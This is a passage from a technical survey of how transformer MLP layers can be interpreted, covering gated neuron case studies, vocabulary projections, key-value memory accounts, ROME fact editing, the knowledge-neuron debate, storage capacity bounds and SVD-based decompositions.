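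Gerstner and Schütze offer an explanation based on earlier research into the stages a transformer goes through. They propose that enrichment neurons add related facts and attributes to a word's representation, which the model needs to recall facts, and that depletion neurons later remove attributes that don't help predict the next token. The timing fits, but they don't test whether removing one class of neuron disrupts the stage it supposedly serves, and leave that to future work. Their six main case studies also provide little evidence for the claim about enrichment neurons, since all six neurons come from the last four layers. They do list several neurons in layer 4 of OLMo-7B that are active on country names and have related places among their top tokens, but say they didn't choose these examples systematically.

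The order may also be specific to gated models. Gerstner and Schütze note that previous researchers found depletion neurons mostly in the earlier layers of GPT-2, which has ordinary GELU neurons. Kearney's erasure neurons in layer 1 fit that pattern.

### Double checking

Gerstner and Schütze found that a neuron's two read vectors often detect the same thing, which they call double checking, even though the vectors are nearly at right angles in most neurons. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1). If (1, 1) is the direction for "well", read vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both detect it.

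Two different read vectors let the neuron respond more precisely. If both were (1, 0), the neuron would be strongly active for any input in the half of the plane where the first coordinate is positive. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), a strongly positive activation requires both coordinates to be positive, which is true in only a quarter of the plane. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this could be why conditional classes are much more common than unconditional ones.

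Double checking fits the combined detector derived above. In the example, w_gate + w_in is (1, 1), the shared concept, though neither read vector points directly at it. In one case study, both read vectors of a neuron in layer 28 of OLMo-7B indicate "well". The neuron's strongest activation in the sample is on "Oh", just before ", well".

### A neuron for "again"

Neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B is a depletion neuron that shows both what can be learned from its weights and what cannot. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) re-examines it with a tool that sorts a neuron's activations by the signs of g and u. The neuron's output vector points along the token vector for "again", and both read vectors point roughly the opposite way, with a cosine of −0.85 between w_in and w_out. Gerstner and Schütze's 2025 paper gives w_in and w_out with reversed signs, which describes the same neuron.

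Over about 20 million tokens of text, g was positive and u negative 67.7% of the time, even though the two read vectors are similar and g and u should therefore usually have the same sign. When g is positive and u negative, the activation is negative, so the neuron subtracts "again". The strongest activations of this kind usually come just before an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". In the earlier paper, Gerstner and Schütze suggested that the neuron keeps the model from predicting the fairly similar word "again" there.

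On 17.3% of tokens, g and u are both negative. The largest activations in this group often occur where "again" is a good continuation, for example after "once". The stream already points towards "again" in these cases, and the neuron adds more of that direction, which is the opposite of depletion. If g = −1 and u = −4, then Swish(g) is −0.27 and the activation is about 1.1, so the neuron adds about 1.1 times its output vector. With ReLU in place of Swish, it would add nothing.

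These activations never exceed 1.58, while the neuron's overall extremes are 3.48 and −5.12. Someone who looked only at the strongest activations would miss the one group of contexts clearly related to "again". The other two sign combinations showed no obvious pattern.

Small negative values of Swish seem to matter in other neurons too. Kong et al. (2026), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, found a small group of neurons in which models use negative inputs to the nonlinearity to handle syntax. Disabling these negative inputs mainly hurt grammar, while a control intervention with a similar effect on overall prediction did more harm on tasks unrelated to grammar. The sum and difference detectors don't cover such cases because they assume the gate is well above zero.

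### Projecting vectors onto the vocabulary

To say that a vector points along "again", one has to compare it with the model's token vectors. A model uses token vectors at the start, as embeddings, and at the end, as the unembedding, which produces the logits. Some models, including Gemma 2, use the same set for both, which is called tying the embeddings. Llama 3.1 8B has two different sets.

The dot product of w_out with each token's unembedding vector is the amount by which the neuron directly raises or lowers that token's logit per unit of activation, ignoring the final normalisation. If the dot product is 0.3 for "Paris" and 0.1 for "London", an activation of 5 raises their logits by 1.5 and 0.5. The "Paris" logit therefore rises by 1 relative to the "London" logit, which multiplies the odds of "Paris" over "London" by e, about 2.7. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities,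 because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged.

On the input side, analysts take the dot product of a detector with every token's embedding. This shows which tokens would increase the detector's response if the stream contained only their embeddings, which is a reasonable approximation in the first layers. Later, the stream contains much more, including something like a provisional prediction of the next token, so analysts often project late-layer detectors onto the unembedding instead, as Gerstner and Schütze did for the "again" neuron. For a gated neuron, they can also project w_gate + w_in. Each token's score is then the sum of its scores for the two read vectors, so a token that matches both moderately well can rank first.

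A list of top tokens is hard to use if the neuron mixes several concepts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, look at kurtosis, which is high when a few tokens score far above or below the rest. They compared the output vectors of random neurons with output vectors from the same layers that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. The median concept vector had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama 2 7B and 95% in OLMo 7B.

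To split up a mixed neuron, the method searches for a vector that stays close to the neuron's weight vector but has higher kurtosis. It then masks the tokens responsible and searches again, 50 times in all. To test the results for gate vectors, a language model wrote 40 texts that matched a vector's description and 40 that didn't. The description passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the matching texts. Across two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, between 46% and 71% of descriptions passed, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. A simpler method, which repeatedly takes the top tokens of the neuron's own projection and masks them, did no better than chance on Gemma 2, so reading down the list of top tokens is not a reliable way to separate a neuron's meanings.

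### What the projections show at different depths

The same projections work for learned features. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, applied them to sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They projected each feature's detector onto the embeddings and its output direction onto the unembedding. They counted a projection as "semantic" if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its scores were concentrated on few tokens. They set the cut-off for each criterion at the median of one reference layer per model and projection. The percentages of semantic projections depend on this choice, but the pattern across layers stayed much the same when they varied it.

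The two projections show that early features in Llama 3.1 8B recognise input tokens and late ones predict output tokens. Many early features have semantic detectors, but almost none do after the first third of the network. The share of features with semantic output directions rises from near zero to over 50% in the last layer.

In the two Gemma models, the share of semantic features is high in the early layers, lower in the middle and high again in the late layers under both projections. On average, about a quarter of the features have semantic output directions. The two projections are bound to give similar results here, because the embeddings are tied and each feature's detector and output direction are closely aligned. This makes the early peak ambiguous, because an early feature that writes towards "cat" could be predicting "cat" as the next token or could equally be recording that the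 current token is "cat".

Liu and Deng checked the output side by intervening on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 100 semantic features per layer, they ran the model on the text where the feature was most active, set the feature to zero and measured the change in the logit of its top token. For comparison, they removed a non-semantic feature of matched size that was active at the same position. Removing the semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features, depending on the layer and model, and 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

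Part of this result is close to guaranteed, since a vector that points along one token's unembedding directly changes that token's logit. The useful finding is that the later layers didn't cancel the effect. The experiment used each feature's strongest example, so typical effects are presumably smaller. As Liu and Deng acknowledge, it also doesn't test the input-side projection, because removing what a feature writes doesn't show what switches the feature on.

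### Where the projections fail

The output-side projection works badly in the early layers of models with untied embeddings. It captures only the direct path from a vector to the logits, whereas most of what an early layer writes first passes through many later layers. Avrahamy and colleagues therefore ran their main tests on layers 18 and 22 of Llama, but could include layer 4 of Gemma because its embeddings are tied. In further tests on early, middle and late layers of both models, their method also beat the random baseline, with the largest gains in the middle and late layers. When embeddings are untied, projecting onto the input embeddings can work better for early neurons, even for their output vectors. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in layer 4 of OLMo-7B that is active on "Italy". With the input embeddings, "Italy" was among the top tokens of its output vector (with the sign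 reversed).

Many vectors in the middle of the network seem to serve later layers instead of the output. Liu and Deng studied one way this happens by projecting each feature's output direction onto the queries and keys of the next attention layer. Attention weighs positions by the dot products of queries, which represent the information sought at a position, and keys, which represent the information available there. In Gemma, the features' average scores were highest in the middle layers, where the fewest features have a clear meaning in terms of tokens.

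They also picked out features whose queries would concentrate on very few other features, and features whose keys would attract a lot of attention. By the median in each set of tests, removing a feature of the first kind changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a matched feature, and removing one of the second kind changed it at least 9 times as much. These features clearly affect the model, even though a list of their tokens might look like noise.

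*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranks GPT-2's neurons by how strongly their output vectors feed into five induction heads, which are attention heads that help the model continue a sequence it has seen before. Replacing the activations of the top 1,000 neurons (2.7% of the total) with their averages removed 19.5% of the heads' benefit, while doing the same to random sets of 1,000 neurons removed 0.1%. The top 100 neurons accounted for less than 1%, so the effect is spread over hundreds of neurons, and reading any single output vector would reveal little of it.

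Even in the last layer, some output vectors have no meaning in terms of tokens. Gerstner and Schütze found two neurons in OLMo-7B that write mostly in directions the unembedding hardly responds to. Such neurons change the length of the final stream, and the final normalisation then divides by that length. This scales all the logits up or down together, which makes the model more or less confident but barely changes which token it ranks first.

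## Reading the layer as a memory of keys and values

The sum over neurons has nearly the same form as an older design, the neural memory that Sukhbaatar and colleagues proposed in 2015. A neural memory consists of pairs of vectors, each with a key k_i and a value v_i. Given an input x, it takes the dot product of x with every key, turns these scores into weights with softmax, and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

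memory(x) = Σ_i p_i v_i, with p_i = exp(k_i · x) / Σ_j exp(k_j · x)

Without its biases, an MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = Σ_i f(k_i · x) v_i

When the layer is read as a key-value memory, each detector is a key and its output vector is the value. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) compared the formulas for the layer and the memory and noted that they differ only in the function applied to the scores. The memory uses softmax, which normalises the scores, while the layer uses a function such as ReLU or GELU, which does not.

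The missing normalisation changes what the layer can output. In the earlier worked example, the scores were 2, 3 and −1, and the ReLU layer's output was (3, 3). Softmax would turn these scores into weights of 0.27, 0.72 and 0.01, giving an output of (0.79, 0.14). A neural memory always returns a weighted average of its values, even if no key matches the input well, and raising one key's score lowers the weight of all the others. In an MLP layer, raising one unit's score doesn't change the weights of the others, and if no ReLU detector is active, the layer adds only its bias.

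Attention layers also have keys and values, but these are unrelated to the MLP layer's, and attention does use softmax. In 2019, Sukhbaatar and colleagues moved the MLP weights into the attention layers as extra keys and values that stay the same for every text. The resulting models worked, but as Geva and colleagues point out, this doesn't show what an ordinary MLP layer has stored.

### One memory per neuron

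Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key responds to a pattern in the text and that its value gives higher probability to the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. They tested this on a 16-layer language model trained on WikiText-103, which contains over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. The model has 4,096 neurons per layer, or 65,536 in total, and they sampled 10 from each layer. For each of these 160 neurons, they computed the activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training data and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of the 25.

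The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as prefixes ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 onwards, more patterns concerned meaning, such as text about television shows. In a further test on 1,600 neurons, removing the last token of a prefix affected the activation less in the upper layers, as expected if those neurons depend less on a particular word.

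An average of 3.6 patterns is a lot for one key. For a neuron in layer 5, nearly all the top prefixes ended in "press", but some were about pressing a button and others about journalists. The experiment also didn't compare the keys with random directions. Prefixes that end in the same word probably have similar vectors in the early layers, so the top 25 prefixes for a random direction might share patterns too.

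Geva and colleagues tested the values by projecting each output vector onto the vocabulary and checking whether its top token was the one that followed the neuron's strongest prefix. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but agreement then rose to 3.5%. Picking a token at random from the vocabulary of about 270,000 would succeed 0.0004% of the time. This is a weak baseline, because always guessing a common word such as "the" would do much better. But the test is also strict, since it allows only one token and one prefix per neuron.

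They also picked the 100 values whose projections put the most probability on a single token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the value's top token followed at least one of the neuron's 50 strongest prefixes. In the clearest case, the top token, "part", followed 92% of the neuron's top prefixes, including one ending in "owing in large".

A layer usually combines many memories, however. On 4,000 prefixes from held-out text, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were typically active, or roughly 400 to 2,000 neurons. In every layer, the output's top token matched no single value's top token in at least about 68% of examples. When there was a match, the token was a very common word 60% of the time, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens 43% of the time. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may hold very common patterns, while other patterns require a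 combination of neurons.

The same held across layers. For about a third of the examples, the model's final prediction was already the residual stream's top token in the bottom few layers. Adding an MLP layer's output usually did not change the stream's top token. When it did, the new top token was usually a compromise that neither the stream nor the MLP layer had ranked first. Geva and colleagues speculate that the layer may work by ruling out the stream's top token.

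*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reading to newer models with gated neurons. A later section covers the paper's comparison with learned features.

### A matrix as an associative memory

There is a second way to treat the layer as a memory, and it does not assign one memory to each neuron. It goes back to work by Kohonen and Anderson in 1972 on linear associative memories, which store many pairs in one matrix by adding up their outer products:

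W = Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ

To retrieve the value that belongs to key k_j, one multiplies the matrix by that key:

W k_j = (k_j · k_j) v_j + Σ_{i≠j} (k_i · k_j) v_i

If the keys have length 1, the first term is the stored value. The second term is interference, the sum of all the other values, each weighted by how much its key overlaps with k_j. If all the keys are at right angles to each other, there is no interference.

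Suppose the matrix W stores two pairs. The key (1, 0) has the value (1, 0), and the key (0.6, 0.8) has the value (0, 1). W then has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying it by the first key gives (1, 0.6), which is the right value plus 0.6 of the wrong one. If we choose the stored value that has the largest dot product with this output, we still get the right one, by 1 to 0.6. If we add a third key, (0.8, −0.6), which also has the value (0, 1), the first key gives (1, 1.4). We then get the wrong value for the first key, although we still get the right value for the other two.

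Least squares can give a more accurate W than adding up outer products. It minimizes the total squared error over all the pairs, which corrects for overlap between the keys. For the first two pairs, the least-squares W has rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) and returns both values exactly. But when there are more keys than dimensions, no matrix can return arbitrary values exactly for all of them.

### Rank-one editing

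Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, apply this second account to the MLP layer, treating only the second matrix, W_out, as the memory. The key is the whole list of neuron activations an input produces, and the value is the output W_out computes from those activations. They note that this differs from the per-neuron view.

| | One memory per neuron | Linear associative memory |
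|---|---|---|
| Key | One neuron's detector | The activations of all the neurons on some input |
| Value | That neuron's output vector | The layer's output for that input |
| Where the memory is | Both matrices | The second matrix only |
| Number of memories | The number of neurons | Not fixed, but interference grows as pairs are added |

The two accounts are algebraically compatible. If e_i is the vector with a 1 for neuron i and 0 everywhere else, then W_out = Σ_i v_i e_iᵀ, which is an associative memory with one key per neuron. These keys are orthogonal, so they don't interfere. But real text activates hundreds of neurons at once, so the keys it produces are overlapping mixtures of the one-neuron keys.

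Meng and colleagues first used a method called causal tracing to look for the layers that matter for recalling facts. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal vectors. They ran the prompt again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually stops the model from answering correctly. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored some of the original vectors to see how much of the right answer's probability came back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise cut this probability from 27.0% to 8.5% on average. Restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject, in a run of ten middle layers, brought back up to 6.6 percentage points. Restoring attention outputs there brought back only 1.6. Restoring a single MLP layer usually had almost no effect, so the method can identify a range of layers but not a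 single one.

They then changed facts with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key for the subject and a value that produces the new answer. The key, k_new, is the activation vector at the subject's last token, averaged over texts with different random openings. The value, v_new, comes from gradient descent, which searches for a layer output that makes the model answer "Paris" while keeping its continuations of "The Space Needle is a" about the same. ROME then updates the matrix:

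W_new = W + Λ (C⁻¹ k_new)ᵀ, with Λ = (v_new − W k_new) / ((C⁻¹ k_new) · k_new)

Here C, estimated from Wikipedia text, is the sum of k kᵀ over many keys. The update is called "rank-one" because it is a single outer product. Multiplying W_new by k_new gives exactly v_new. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the dot product of C⁻¹ k_new with k.

The factor C⁻¹ limits how much an edit changes other memories. In the two-pair example with the least-squares matrix, C⁻¹ times the first key is (1, −0.75), whose dot product with the second key is 0, so an edit can change the first value from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) without changing the second. Using the plain key instead of C⁻¹ k_new would shift the second output's first coordinate by −1.2. A real layer receives far more keys than it has neurons, so ROME can only keep the total disturbance small.

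The derivation assumes that W is already the least-squares solution for the old keys and values, and that C is invertible. Using it on a language model also assumes that the Wikipedia sample is representative and that the subject produces a similar key in different contexts.

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that initially have a lower probability under the model than the true ones. The table shows the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer must remain more probable.

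| Method | Edit succeeds | Succeeds with other wording | Similar subjects stay correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The knowledge neuron method (Dai et al., 2022) changes the weights of a few neurons it links to a fact. It barely worked here, while ROME did well on all three measures. However, human raters found text from ROME-edited models somewhat less fluent than text from models edited with constrained fine-tuning.

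### What "memory" adds to "detector and output"

Like the sum over neurons, the memory formulas hold for any weights, so they are no evidence that a layer stores facts. This is true even of a more elaborate version. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, prove that an MLP layer is exactly a memory of its own input-output pairs. ("Hebbian" is a traditional name for memories built by adding up outer products.) Take F inputs x_i, let y_i be the layer's output for x_i, and write φ(x) for the vector of neuron activations. Then for every input z,

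MLP(z) = (1/F) Σ_i y_i K(x_i, z), with K(x, z) = φ(x)ᵀ S⁻¹ φ(z)

where S is the average of φ(x_i) φ(x_i)ᵀ. The proof takes one line. Since y_i is W_out φ(x_i), the sum equals W_out S S⁻¹ φ(z), which is W_out φ(z). The only requirement is that S be invertible, so a layer with random weights passes too.

The success of ROME is also weaker evidence than it looks. Its formula follows from the assumption that W already stores a set of pairs, but one can derive the same formula without that assumption. Whatever W contains, W_new is the matrix that sends k_new to v_new with the least change to the layer's outputs on typical inputs, measured by total squared distance. A successful edit therefore shows that the layer's output at the subject can steer the answer, and that the subject's activations are distinctive enough that the edit has little effect on other subjects. It doesn't show that the old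 fact was in the matrix. The method also isn't specific to MLP layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) starts from the observation that any linear map can be treated as an associative memory, and applies the method to several linear maps inside Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer.

Calling the layer a memory most naturally means that training has stored particular associations in its weights, such as the one between the Space Needle and Seattle, and that an input close enough to a stored key will retrieve the association. This claim goes beyond the algebra and, unlike the split into detectors and output vectors, could be false. It raises the questions of whether a small set of weights holds a given fact, whether changing the fact in those weights changes it everywhere, and whether the number of facts a layer can hold fits what a memory of its size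 allows.

### The knowledge neuron dispute

Dai and colleagues made a strong version of the claim, arguing that a fact such as "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" depends on two to five "knowledge neurons". They found these neurons by adding up gradients as each neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value. Setting the neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer and had little effect on answers about other facts.

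In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the same search on grammar. In the language model BERT, they found one neuron for the singular determiners "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". The search picked out the plural neuron for every pair they tried of a plural determiner and a noun. Setting this neuron to zero also lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "several" and "both", even though the search hadn't used them.

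But setting the neurons to zero flipped at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect determiner. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The plural neuron also affected the word "scattered", which is grammatical with singular nouns but more common with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights hold "token expression patterns", which partly reflect how often words occur together, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

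They also tested ROME. After they edited GPT-2 XL to output Rome as the capital of Canada, it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit made it name a lawyer as the person to see for a toothache, it still named a dentist for "tooth pain". ROME succeeded at least 96% of the time on the edited statements themselves, but scored much lower on datasets built to test such reversals and synonyms.

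These results are strong evidence against the idea that two to five neurons hold a fact, but weaker evidence against the idea that the whole layer is a memory. Geva and colleagues had already found hundreds of neurons active at once, and Arora and colleagues needed about a hundred to control verb agreement. Finding grammar in the same layers as facts is also compatible with the layer being a memory, since a memory can store associations between words as well as between cities and countries.

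ROME's failures fit the associative account quite well. A memory that returns Rome when given Canada won't necessarily return Canada when given Rome, because that would take a separate key. Meng and colleagues had themselves pointed out that the reversed statement needs its own edit. "Tooth pain" presumably produces different activations from "toothache", so an edit to one need not affect the other. The failures do rule out the idea that ROME finds and changes one central record of a fact on which all the model's other outputs about it depend. If "knowledge" means such a record, then Niu and colleagues are right that these edits don't change it.

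### Where a fact is and where to change it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the best layer for editing a fact is the one that seems to store it. They used 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew. Causal tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, where the usual methods make their edits, yet ROME worked very well at almost every layer they tried. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last.

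Tracing also didn't predict which edits would work best. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. The scores were so close to the maximum that little variation between facts was left to explain, but Hase and colleagues found the same result with other measures of success, another model and another dataset.

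They also tried tasks that should have brought editing and tracing closer together, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The best match came from making the model give the right answer when noise obscured the subject, which is close to what causal tracing does. On that task, tracing explained an extra 3% of the variation.

This seems to conflict with Meng and colleagues, who found that edits worked best in the same middle layers where their traces peaked. But they compared averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. Both findings can be true if the middle layers are good places to edit in general, wherever a particular fact is stored. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store any given fact and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They still consider tracing informative about where a model carries factual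 information, but they see where to intervene as a different question. Niu and colleagues also found a mismatch between tracing and editing, but they object to the further conclusion that understanding a mechanism may not help to change it. They blame focusing only on MLP layers and expect a fuller account, including attention, to do better.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, argue more generally against using edits as evidence of where a model stores a behaviour. In an example where such evidence looked strong, they searched for the best possible edit at randomly chosen locations and found that these edits could work as well as retraining the whole model for the behaviour. Since a good enough optimiser can succeed almost anywhere, a successful edit in one place is weak evidence that the behaviour was stored there before the edit.

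Theory gives another reason to doubt that facts have to be stored in MLP layers. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, study a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer on an artificial recall task. They prove that it can answer perfectly if the number of parameters in either layer grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. The matrices that produce attention's values can therefore store the facts instead.

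### How many facts a layer can hold

A memory works if its output is closer to the right stored value than to any other, even if it doesn't match that value exactly. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) say that a layer stores a set of facts if, for every key, its output has a larger dot product with the correct value than with any other value. If the values are token vectors, the right token gets the highest score.

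A single matrix can store far more pairs under this looser standard. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns can return arbitrary values exactly for at most 1,000 keys. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) puts the limit for ranking the right value first at d² = 2n log n, where d is the dimension and n is the number of pairs. With a natural logarithm, that gives about 46,500 pairs for d = 1,000.

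No design can scale much better than this. If each of F keys can have any of V values, there are V^F possible sets of facts, and telling them apart takes F log₂ V bits. Storing a million facts, each with 1,000 possible answers, takes about 10 million bits. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to F log V. Dugan and colleagues cite several experiments in which trained language models stored facts at this optimal rate, up to a constant factor.

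This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each neuron stores one fact. In a stream with 1,000 dimensions, a neuron's detector and output vector together use 2,000 parameters. At one bit per parameter, the million facts above would need only about 10 parameters each. Garcia and colleagues object to per-neuron accounts of storage for this reason. Their objection doesn't apply to the weaker claim that neurons respond to patterns, since one neuron can help to retrieve many facts.

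To show how an MLP layer could be this efficient, Dugan and colleagues built one from explicit formulas. The first part maps each key exactly to a short code, whose length grows only logarithmically with the number of values. The second part is a matrix that expands the code into a vector close enough to the right value. This works because randomly projecting vectors into fewer dimensions roughly preserves their dot products. The layer needs more parameters if the values are bunched together. A measure of how easy the values are to tell apart predicted the layer size needed, both for these constructed layers and for ones trained by gradient descent.

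Garcia and colleagues take a more direct route, with a gated layer whose read vectors are random and whose output matrix is a sum of outer products, as in the linear memory. They split the margin, by which the right value beats each rival, into a signal and an interference term, which they call cross-talk. For randomly spread keys and values, the smallest margin over F facts is at least about

1 − c √(F log F / (m d))

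where m is the number of neurons, d is the dimension and c is a constant. Interference grows with the square root of F because the leaked values point in random directions and partly cancel. The margin stays positive as long as m × d, and hence the number of parameters, grows in proportion to F log F. This bound closely matched the margins that they measured in constructed layers.

Inside a transformer, however, a margin barely above zero isn't enough. The MLP layer receives its key through attention, which mixes in some of the surrounding text, so the key never exactly matches the stored one. When Garcia and colleagues put trained fact-storing layers into a small transformer, the layers stored every fact once the smallest margin was above zero, but the transformer's answers became reliable only when the margin was clearly larger. Dugan and colleagues found a related trade-off. Rescaling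 bunched-up values to spread them out evenly can make a constructed layer up to 32 times smaller, but it also makes the layer more sensitive to small input changes and harder for a transformer to use.

These constructions prove that an MLP layer can reach the optimal rate with overlapping memories, but they don't show how trained layers store facts. Layers trained by gradient descent needed about 20 times fewer parameters than those Dugan and colleagues constructed, and 6 to 10 times fewer than the best ones Garcia and colleagues constructed, so training evidently finds a more efficient solution.

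### Many edits, or a new layer

Interference should make a memory worse as edits accumulate. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes this pattern for ROME. Applying the original version to one fact after another can make the model collapse. A corrected version, r-ROME, avoids the collapse, but performance on other tasks still declines slowly as edits add up. *Memory in Large Language Models* takes this as a sign that a model's weights can absorb only so many edits. The associative account offers a reason, since each update slightly disturbs other keys. But correcting the method prevented the collapse, so interference isn't the only cause.

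Garcia and colleagues avoid accumulating edits by replacing the whole layer. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text about books and their authors, keeping its fact-storing MLP layer frozen. To change some of the facts, they trained a new MLP layer on the revised set and swapped it in without adjusting anything else. With 10% of the facts changed, the swap scored 0.999 on a measure that combines successful edits, unchanged facts and reworded prompts, while AlphaEdit, the best existing editing method they tried, scored 0.550. The swap raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on the rest of the text by only 2%.

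The MLP layer in this model really is a memory, because the experimenters filled it with a known list of facts and trained the rest of the network to use it. Nobody has such a list for a pretrained language model, and its MLP layers also do much besides recall facts, so there is no complete set of keys and values to build the replacement from.

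## Regrouping neurons with matrix factorisation

If a feature is spread over many neurons, combining those neurons into a new unit may recover it. Matrix factorisation does this with the model's existing weights or activations, without training a second network to imitate the layer. The same weights or activations can be combined in infinitely many ways, so each method needs a rule for choosing one.

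### One matrix, many decompositions

Any matrix W is a sum of outer products:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each term is a rank-one piece that reads along v_c and writes along u_c. (These are the usual letters for factorisations. Here v_c is the read direction, whereas v_i in earlier formulas was an output vector.) If the u_c are the columns of a matrix U and the v_c are the columns of V, then W = U Vᵀ. For any invertible matrix M,

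W = (U M)(M⁻¹ Vᵀ)

so the columns of U M and the rows of M⁻¹ Vᵀ form another set of pieces with exactly the same sum. The table shows two ways to split the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1).

| | Reads | Writes | Contribution for the input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Second split | (1, −1) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

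Both splits give the output (2, 1), but two units respond in the first and only one in the second. The matrix alone gives no reason to prefer one split over the other.

The number of pieces is also an open question. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) proposes that a trained weight matrix is implicitly the product of two matrices with a wider inner dimension. One unpacks the features that share neurons in the previous layer, and the other packs the newly computed features into the next layer's neurons. Parameter decomposition, covered in a later section, instead uses training to choose the pieces.

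### Singular vectors

The singular value decomposition (SVD) chooses by orthogonality. It writes

W = Σ_c σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

where the read directions v_c have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another, and so are the write directions u_c. The singular value σ_c says how strongly the matrix passes a signal from v_c to u_c. The first read direction is the one that W stretches most, and keeping only the largest few terms gives the closest approximation to W with that many pieces. If the singular values are all different, the only freedom left is to reverse the signs of u_c and v_c together.

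Millidge and Black (2022) applied the SVD to attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 models and projected the singular vectors onto the vocabulary. In the later blocks of GPT-2 Medium, they judged about 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors to be clearly interpretable, such as one whose top words were about politics. The first singular vector was usually an exception and mostly reflected how common the tokens were. Few directions were interpretable in the earliest layers. They also used GPT-3 to label the first 30 directions of every MLP layer in three sizes of GPT-2. It assigned a meaning to roughly 70–80% of them, though it tended to do so even when the words were unrelated.

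Random matrices showed no such themes, so the structure comes from training. But this baseline doesn't show that singular vectors are better than other ways of splitting the same trained matrix. Millidge and Black also deleted single directions from the weights. Deleting a "fire" direction in an attention head made the model less likely to predict "fire" on prompts where that word was expected, but deleting one direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

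More recent work has turned singular vectors into units. Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, split the MLP matrices of GPT-2 models into "Detector-Effector Units" and measure how much each contributes directly to a prediction. The method needs no training and is orders of magnitude faster than methods that require it. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, learn a number between 0 and 1 that scales each singular direction's contribution and so indicates how important that direction is. Xue and Andrzejak stress that their units stay faithful to the original weights. Every exact factorisation, including both splits in the table, has this advantage over a trained imitation.

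### What orthogonality and the nonlinearity cost

Suppose a matrix stores two pairs, as in the earlier memory example: the key (1, 0) with the value (1, 0), and the key (0.6, 0.8) with the value (0, 1). The keys overlap, so the SVD cannot return them. Its first read direction is (0.89, 0.45), halfway between the two keys, and its first write direction is an equal mixture of the two values. The second piece is built from the difference between the keys and the difference between the values. Someone who interpreted these pieces as the matrix's mechanisms would find one unit for "either key" and one for "the first key rather than the second".

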